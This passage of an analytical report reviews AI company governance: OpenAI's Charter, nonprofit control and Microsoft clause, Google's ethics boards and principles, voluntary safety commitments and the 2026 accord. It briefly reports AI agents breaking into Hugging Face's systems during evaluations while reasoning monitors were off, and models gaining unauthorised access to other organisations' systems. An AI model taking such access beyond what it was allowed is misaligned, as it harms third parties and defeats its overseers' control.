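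The caps mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Suppose they added up to $300 billion. If the company paid its owners $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive the $700 billion above the caps, but it would receive almost nothing if the company paid out $300 billion.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI agreed to license only technology that fell short of AGI, which left the nonprofit free to decide what to do with AGI itself, including not selling it. But a contract needs a firmer test than the Charter's definition. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the wording through the two companies' statements and press reports:

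- Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported in December 2024, AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most its earliest investors could receive.
- In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- On 27 February 2026 they said that the definition and the process had not changed.
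- On 27 April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence, no longer exclusive, would run through 2032.

Willison inferred from the April wording that the clause was no longer in force, and The Verge agreed. The clause had already lost much of its protective value. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's plans, noted that Microsoft's rights had stopped excluding AGI in October 2025.

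### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. GZERO Media (2024) reported that about 700 employees threatened to leave and that Microsoft promised to hire all of them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. But OpenAI depended on its staff and on Microsoft's computers, and the board could not make the staff or Microsoft stay. Microsoft had no vote, but Semafor credits Microsoft's offer to hire the staff with reversing the decision. Microsoft later acknowledged to the British competition regulator that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025). No legal condition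 that OpenAI has since accepted would prevent its staff and a large investor from reversing a board decision again.

### The restructuring of 2025

The new board announced that the mission would require far more capital, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025). In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity for health care, education and science.

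The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October, after the two officials obtained 20 concessions and agreed not to object. The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison.

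| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can halt a model's release |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, without the caps | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares, without the caps |

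The strongest conditions concern safety. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board.

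Not For Private Gain judged the outcome to be much better than the first plan but worse than the old structure. Almost the same people sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors mostly supervise themselves. Other shareholders can dismiss the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit's right to more shares takes effect only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could tempt it to favour speed over caution.

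With the same invented figures as before, a 26% share would give the nonprofit $260 billion of a $1 trillion payout instead of $700 billion, and $78 billion of a $300 billion payout instead of almost nothing. The nonprofit gave up much of what it would have gained from extreme success, the case the caps were designed for, in return for a larger share of ordinary success.

OpenAI also cut its mission to one sentence in its tax filing for 2024 and dropped the reference to safety, as Willison (2026) showed in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. Fortune (2026) reported the concern of Alnoor Ebrahim, the scholar of nonprofits who first noticed the change. The change probably attracted more attention than it deserved, because the new sentence is nearly identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, where the promises about safety come a few lines later.

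### The first year under the conditions

Not For Private Gain (2026) checked the conditions one by one in September. The best evidence that the conditions work came from Kolter, who testified that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also said nobody had resisted.

The Hugging Face break-in is the main evidence on the other side. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. The software that monitors agents' reasoning was not running on those tests. Outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule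 that directors consider only the mission when deciding on safety. That seems fair, since a careless decision does not prove that the directors put profit first.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and it has no publicly known staff of its own. During Musk's lawsuit, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives the nonprofit the final say on safety.

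The agreement also required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter are two of eleven directors, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The agreement's first anniversary passed in October, and OpenAI appears not to have published one.

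OpenAI has done badly at keeping the Charter's promise to diligently minimise conflicts of interest. About two months after the agreement, it signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation. Such shareholdings don't prove that a deal was bad, but a company diligently minimising conflicts would have fewer of them.

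The record on spreading the benefits is thinner. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. It gave away about $41 million that year, about one dollar for every 4,000 it held. The comparison is harsh because the restructuring was only two months old at the end of 2025. In March 2026 the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, less than 1% of its assets.

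### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who now owns a rival AI company, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for turning a charity into a business. He wanted up to $134 billion, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came without conditions and that the company needed the for-profit structure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

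On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had sued after the three-year limit had passed (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case, including a claim against Microsoft (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk said he would appeal.

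The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises, so the case is not evidence either way. It was useful to outsiders mainly for the testimony of people like Kolter and Taylor.

### Which text stands

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) did not mention the Charter or the promise to stop competing. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects that it will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. The passage does not specify what would trigger this cooperation, and it does not require OpenAI to give way to anyone.

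Many readers took the new list as a replacement. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) treated it as a revision of the older text and concluded that OpenAI had become less concerned with AGI. In June OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", again meaning the new ones. Some accounts even reported that OpenAI had deleted the promise to stop competing.

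The 2018 Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and Not For Private Gain found in September that it still contained the promise. Under its agreement with California, OpenAI "will publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware set the same condition, and a lawyer in its attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Both texts are therefore current statements by OpenAI, but only the 2018 Charter is part of its agreements with the two states.

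That gives the promise less force than it might seem:

- The explicit duty is to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain, which welcomed the condition, noted that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before changing the company's mission in its "Delaware charter". That phrase means the certificate of incorporation, not the 2018 Charter. OpenAI has no express duty to give notice before it edits the Charter, although deleting the promise would probably start a dispute about whether it was still publishing the right document.
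- The agreement is between OpenAI and the attorney general, so members of the public probably can't enforce it.

The rule about safety decisions might help indirectly. If racing against a safer rival counts as a safety issue, the directors would have to decide without considering shareholders. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security".

The promise therefore lost most of its legal weight in October 2025, when the company stopped being bound to put the Charter's principles ahead of profit. The new principles of April 2026 changed the emphasis but not the legal position. They fit poorly with Altman's assurance, in the same document, that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change.

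### Could the trigger ever apply?

Some critics argued in 2026 that the charter's condition for OpenAI to stop competing had already been met. Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, which would put AGI well within two years. Anthropic, a safety-focused rival founded by former OpenAI employees, had also moved ahead commercially. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) put its annualized revenue above $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI. On this argument, OpenAI should stop competing and help Anthropic if it meant what it wrote in the charter.

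OpenAI has not responded to the argument, which has merit but also a gap. The promise applies only if another project comes close to AGI "before we do", and Altman was predicting that OpenAI would reach it. Revenue is weak evidence of which company is ahead, because a company can sell more without getting closer to AGI. Anthropic's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so OpenAI could dispute that Anthropic is safety-conscious enough.

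The two-year trigger is also ambiguous in a close race. If a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 70% chance, the trigger alone would require OpenAI to stop, but the words "before we do" suggest that it can carry on. If everyone expects AGI soon, several laboratories could pass the 50% mark together, and the outcome would depend on small differences between them. Outsiders cannot measure those differences, since each company keeps its strongest models private for a while.

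The Charter also does not specify who would estimate the odds or what would happen if the rival did not want help. An agreement not to compete between two of the largest laboratories might also raise problems under competition law.

Some of these problems could be solved. In the October 2025 deal with Microsoft, where money depended on the answer, OpenAI accepted an outside panel to check whether it had reached AGI. It could have asked a similar panel to estimate a rival's chances of reaching AGI each year. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its annual report that it is still committed to the promise and to explain how it has prepared. The promise counts as untested. As written, it can take effect only if OpenAI's leaders choose to apply it, and they would have to do so when they had the most to lose by giving way.

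### The publishing forecast

OpenAI predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It did publish less, but competition was also a reason. In February 2019, ten months after the Charter, it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, for fear of misuse, and released it that November. Its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 omitted the model's size, design and training method, citing the competitive landscape as well as safety. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", which makes competition look more important.

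There are exceptions, such as the two models OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI also published its models' discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". But its AI found these results, whereas the forecast was about OpenAI's research on AI itself.

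The claim that sharing safety research would become more important is harder to score because there is no measure of importance. OpenAI has shared more about its failures, including a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside groups that will examine OpenAI's models and publish what they find, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI deserves little credit for foresight on the forecast as a whole, because it controlled the outcome.

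### The four questions

The Charter, the nonprofit's control and the Microsoft clause were meant to support one another, but they have fared differently.

| Question | The Charter | Nonprofit control | Microsoft clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it form? | Met, in 2018 | Met, from the start | Met, in 2019 |
| Did it get the powers asked for? | Partly met: OpenAI must publish it, but it does not bind the company directly | Partly met: full control until 2025, then safety decisions and the choice of directors | Not met: the companies weakened it and then dropped it |
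| Did the necessary members join? | Partly met: OpenAI adopted it, but no rival has made an agreement under it | Partly met: staff and Microsoft defeated the board in 2023 | Met: Microsoft signed |
| Did conduct change? | Not met, as far as outsiders can tell | Partly met: the safety committee delayed two models | Not met: nobody ever invoked it |

The score for the nonprofit's effect on conduct rests on Kolter's testimony. OpenAI has not disclosed which models his committee delayed, for how long, or what the company changed before releasing them. If the overdue annual report included these details, outsiders could judge whether the committee had made the models safer or only delayed their release. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and new shareholders would give the directors on both boards more reason to resist such delays.

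## Ethics boards and shared principles at AI companies

In 2014, four years before OpenAI's Charter, the founders of DeepMind made an ethics board a condition of selling their company to Google. Over the next five years, AI companies recruited outside advisers, listed things they would not build, and signed joint principles with their rivals. From 2023, governments organised the joint promises, and six companies signed the latest one at the White House in September 2026.

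### DeepMind's board

Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, thought they might one day build human-level AI and did not want Google alone to control it. Suleyman later said Google had agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work.

Google never published the members or powers of DeepMind's ethics board, so nearly everything outsiders know comes from leaks. In 2019 the magazine 1843 reported that a contract would give the board control of human-level AI if DeepMind ever built it, and that all three founders were members. In 2023 the New York Times reported that the board had met only once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk helped found OpenAI, a competitor, later in 2015.

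Both reports may be right, since a contract can give power to a board that never meets. But such a board could hardly have known whether DeepMind was nearing the point where the board's power began.

DeepMind's founders also tried to get legal independence from Google. According to the Wall Street Journal, they spent years negotiating for a structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google turned them down, and DeepMind told its staff in the spring of 2021 that the talks were over. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of its work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research group.

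A less ambitious panel left more of a public record. In 2016 DeepMind asked a group of outsiders to review its work with British hospitals, and it published their names. The reviewers were free to criticise the company and wrote two public annual reports. They had no say in whether the panel continued, and it ended when Google took over DeepMind's health team in November 2018.

### Nine days of an advisory council

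Google announced its own outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019, and this time named the members at once. The eight included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state and the head of a drone company. They were to meet four times that year to discuss difficult cases such as facial recognition. They could advise Google but not block its decisions.

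More than 2,000 Google employees then signed a petition against one of the council's members, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. James was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met, and said it would start over. It has not announced a successor.

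Secrecy protected DeepMind's board from this kind of campaign, but it also kept outsiders from noticing when the board stopped meeting. Google's council was visible enough to attract protest, and since it had no powers, Google lost little by closing it.

### What Google said it would not build

Google's staff had already won a larger concession. In 2017 the company began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out vehicles and people in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking for a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology", and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. A week later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles with seven aims and a list of four things the company would not pursue:

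- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would go ahead despite a material risk if it thought the benefits substantially greater;
- weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

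The words "principal purpose" matter most. Software that finds people in drone footage is mainly for observation, even if an officer later uses the result to choose a target. Google could therefore have argued that the list allowed Project Maven, the contract that had caused the protest. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with the military in areas including cyber security, training, and search and rescue.

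Google's AI principles affected at least one decision. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It added that parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications, so the principles may not have been the only reason. By December 2022 Google was one of four companies sharing a later Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. It also held a contract with the Israeli government, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against that work.

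Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that shared their values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out any particular use.

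Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that Google had dropped the commitment without asking its employees or the public. In May 2024, before the change, nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, had signed a letter asking it to end its contracts with military organisations.

The competition argument supports doing more military work, but it does not explain why Google also had to give up its limits on surveillance. Google had been free all along to provide most of what a defence ministry buys, including cloud computing and cyber security.

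Military work grew after the change. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it chose Google's Gemini as the first model on a new AI service for its roughly three million staff. By 2026 the change had spread across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, on the growing military use of commercial AI from companies that had once broadly prohibited it.

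### The Partnership on AI and the Asilomar principles

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. Members committed to eight tenets, including to seek to make AI benefit as many people as possible, do open research on its effects, work to make systems reliable and understandable, and oppose uses that violated human rights or international conventions. The Partnership said it did not intend to lobby governments. Charities, universities and news organisations also joined and held half the board seats.

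Two departures in 2020 showed the limits of the Partnership on AI. Baidu left, having become the first Chinese member in 2018. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October because it had not seen the Partnership change how member companies behaved or get them to consult civil society regularly. The Partnership has still produced useful guidance, for instance on labelling AI-generated images and releasing large models, but companies don't have to follow it.

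The Asilomar principles came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in California in January 2017. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of voting participants supported. Hassabis and Musk were among the signatories. The fifth principle, headed "Race Avoidance", read in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

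People signed the principles as individuals, so no company broke a promise by ignoring them. The companies still cooperated to some extent. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results.

The record on corner-cutting is worse. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, which organised Asilomar, asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies. According to Axios, they concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at dangerous thresholds. This finding is not much weakened by the reviewers' reliance on mainly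 public documents, or by several of them being well-known advocates of stricter rules, because anyone can see in a public document that a written promise has been weakened.

There are recent signs of restraint too. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. But this was one company's decision about its own product, whereas the principle was that teams should hold back together.

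### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 seven companies gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments. They would test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, guard their models' weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and publish what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but the reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that nobody had said who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

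At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed a more specific set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list of signatories later grew to 20. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain what the company would do if it reached one. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold.

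| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Main promise | Test models, protect them and report on them | Set risk thresholds and stop if safeguards cannot keep below them | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Outside check | External testing, with no named auditor | Left largely to each company's framework | An auditor or evaluator that each company hires |
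| Deadline | None | Frameworks due by February 2025 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

### What the compliance studies measured

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the wording of the original text. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%), and the whole group settled the rest.

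The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 had published nothing that earned a point. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because no company met all three indicators for this commitment. The five companies that scored could therefore have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

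Three features of the method make the 53% hard to read as a rate of promises kept:

- A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how.
- A point can be nearly free. Companies that make no image or audio models earned full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio. Every company earned the point for joining a forum to share information, because all of them belonged to the same government consortium.
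- Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway.

The first makes the score too low, and the second makes it too high. The third directly affects the question about conduct, which cannot be answered by counting published documents.

The simplest test of the Seoul commitments is whether a company published a framework at all. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met them. Later that year, eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

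*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that existed against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the field can't fully explain the low scores.

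These percentages are not comparable with the 53% for the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any adequate published evidence, whereas Stelling and colleagues compared company policies with what a nuclear operator would have to write. Stelling and colleagues also scored documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework, and that only Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

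The companies' wording matters more than their total scores. Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, without making clear who had the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. The Seoul promise to stop applies only when a company reaches a threshold, so a company that sets a vague one will seldom have to admit reaching it.

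Legislators have since given companies' safety frameworks some legal force. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company can therefore reduce its exposure to these fines by promising less. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks signatories for a framework.

### The accord of September 2026

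The third joint pledge came after a summer of security failures, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a single page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company undertakes to have:

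1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cyber security and biological threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team with the authority to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

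The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

The layers follow a design used in corporate finance, where managers, internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee each check the one before. They address a real weakness, since Stelling and colleagues had found that seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. But the accord has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. An auditor would judge whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed.

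Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had a large part in writing the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said he began thinking about it at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he wrote the draft. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed commitments in 2023, attended the meeting but did not sign. Nvidia signed, although it mainly sells the chips that others use.

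Trump called the accord "morally binding". The administration announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. The companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had promised it before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI, for example, already had a safety committee of directors. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and the best-known advocate of slowing down, said the accord was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

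The accord initially had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories, and the White House published a timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a softer commitment for the last step, that companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

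These dates make the accord easier to assess than its predecessors, because a company will either have an auditor on 1 January 2027 or not. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge, because the auditors report to the company's own directors and none of the four layers requires publication. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the question is a good one. Two people had proposed an answer seven years earlier.

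### Licensed private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, proposed what they called regulatory markets. They thought that governments lacked the skill to write detailed rules for AI and that companies could not be left to write their own. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) they divided the work:

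1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits.
3. AI developers have to buy the services of one of them, and can choose which.
4. The private regulators invent their own methods and compete for clients.
5. The government checks the results and takes away the licence of a regulator that falls short.

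The private regulators would compete on price and convenience but not on how well they protected the public, because each would have to achieve the outcomes the government set. A company could choose a cheaper or cleverer regulator, but a lax one would lose its licence.

The accord resembles this plan only in that private bodies do the checking and the companies choose and pay them. It has none of the plan's safeguards against lax auditing. No government has set the outcomes or licensed the auditors. An auditor that is lenient with its client risks only its reputation, and the client can hire a different one the next year. Clark and Hadfield's regulators would also have set requirements for the developers, whereas the accord's auditors only assess controls that the developers wrote.

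In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of their plan, Clark and Hadfield accepted that governments would need enough expertise to judge results and that the threat of losing a licence had to be realistic. Judging by results works for road accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but works badly for rare catastrophes. If the clients of one private regulator ran a 1% chance of a disaster each year and the clients of another ran a 0.1% chance, the first group would have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years and the second 99%. A government that looked only at outcomes would probably renew both licences, though the first regulator's clients were ten times as likely to have a disaster in any year. Smaller failures, such as agents that break into other companies' systems, happen more often and would give a better measure, provided that companies had to report them.

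The EU's AI Act comes closer to the plan for some high-risk products, because national authorities approve the private bodies that certify those products. That arrangement excludes general-purpose models, the kind the accord covers.

### The four questions

| Question | Outside oversight at DeepMind and Google | Google's limits on use | Joint promises, 2016–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it form? | Partly met: DeepMind's board reportedly met once, Google's council never | Met, in 2018 | Met each time |
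| Did it get the powers asked for? | Not met: Google refused DeepMind independence, and its council could only advise | Partly met: narrower than staff wanted, and Google could repeal the list | Partly met: no pledge has penalties, but California can fine companies that break their own frameworks |
| Did the necessary members join? | Not met: Google kept control | Partly met: only Google had to agree, and it withdrew in 2025 | Partly met: most leading American laboratories signed; the three Chinese signatories at Seoul published no framework |
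| Did conduct change? | Not met, as far as outsiders can tell | Partly met: Google left Project Maven, then expanded its military work | Partly met: 12 companies published frameworks, and four have since weakened promises to pause |

The market Clark and Hadfield proposed is rated "not met" on all four questions for the most capable models. The accord could still become a step towards it, because the signatories have conceded that a law may follow. A law licensing their auditors would supply the main thing missing.

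## What separated the good forecasts from the bad

Clark and Hadfield's plan for licensed regulators brings the number of scored proposals, laws and pledges to 23. In the table, "nearest match" means the year when what each one called for, or the closest thing to it, came into being.

| Proposal | Proposed | Nearest match | Formed? | Got its powers? | Members joined? | Conduct changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
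| AI science panel | 2018 | 2025 | Met | Partly | Partly | Not met |
| International AI regulator | 2018 | 2026 | Partly | Partly | Not met | Not met |
| International AI laboratory | 2017 | None | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Eleven UN cyber norms | 2015 | 2015 | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Russia's cyber treaty | 1999 | None | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| US and Chinese agreement on trade secrets | 2015 | 2015 | Met | Met | Met | Partly |
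| Digital Geneva Convention | 2017 | None | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Paris Call | 2018 | 2018 | Met | Met | Partly | Not met |
| Pall Mall code for states | 2024 | 2025 | Met | Met | Partly | Not met |
| CLEAR | 2016 | None | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Silent participant in chats | 2018 | None | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Apple's photo scanning | 2021 | None | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
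| US digital security commission | 2016 | None | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Burr and Feinstein's draft | 2016 | None | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act | 2015 | 2016 | Met | Met | Partly | Partly |
| Australia's Assistance and Access Act | 2018 | 2018 | Met | Met | Partly | Not met |
| OpenAI's Charter | 2018 | 2018 | Met | Partly | Partly | Not met |
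| OpenAI's nonprofit control | 2015 | 2015 | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| OpenAI's Microsoft clause | 2019 | 2019 | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Outside oversight at DeepMind and Google | 2014 | 2015 | Partly | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Google's limits on use | 2018 | 2018 | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Joint promises by AI companies | 2016 | 2016 | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
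| Licensed private regulators | 2019 | None | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Twelve of the 23 proposed arrangements were set up, and two more were partly set up. Six received the proposed powers, and three gained every member they needed. None fully changed conduct, although five had some effect on it.

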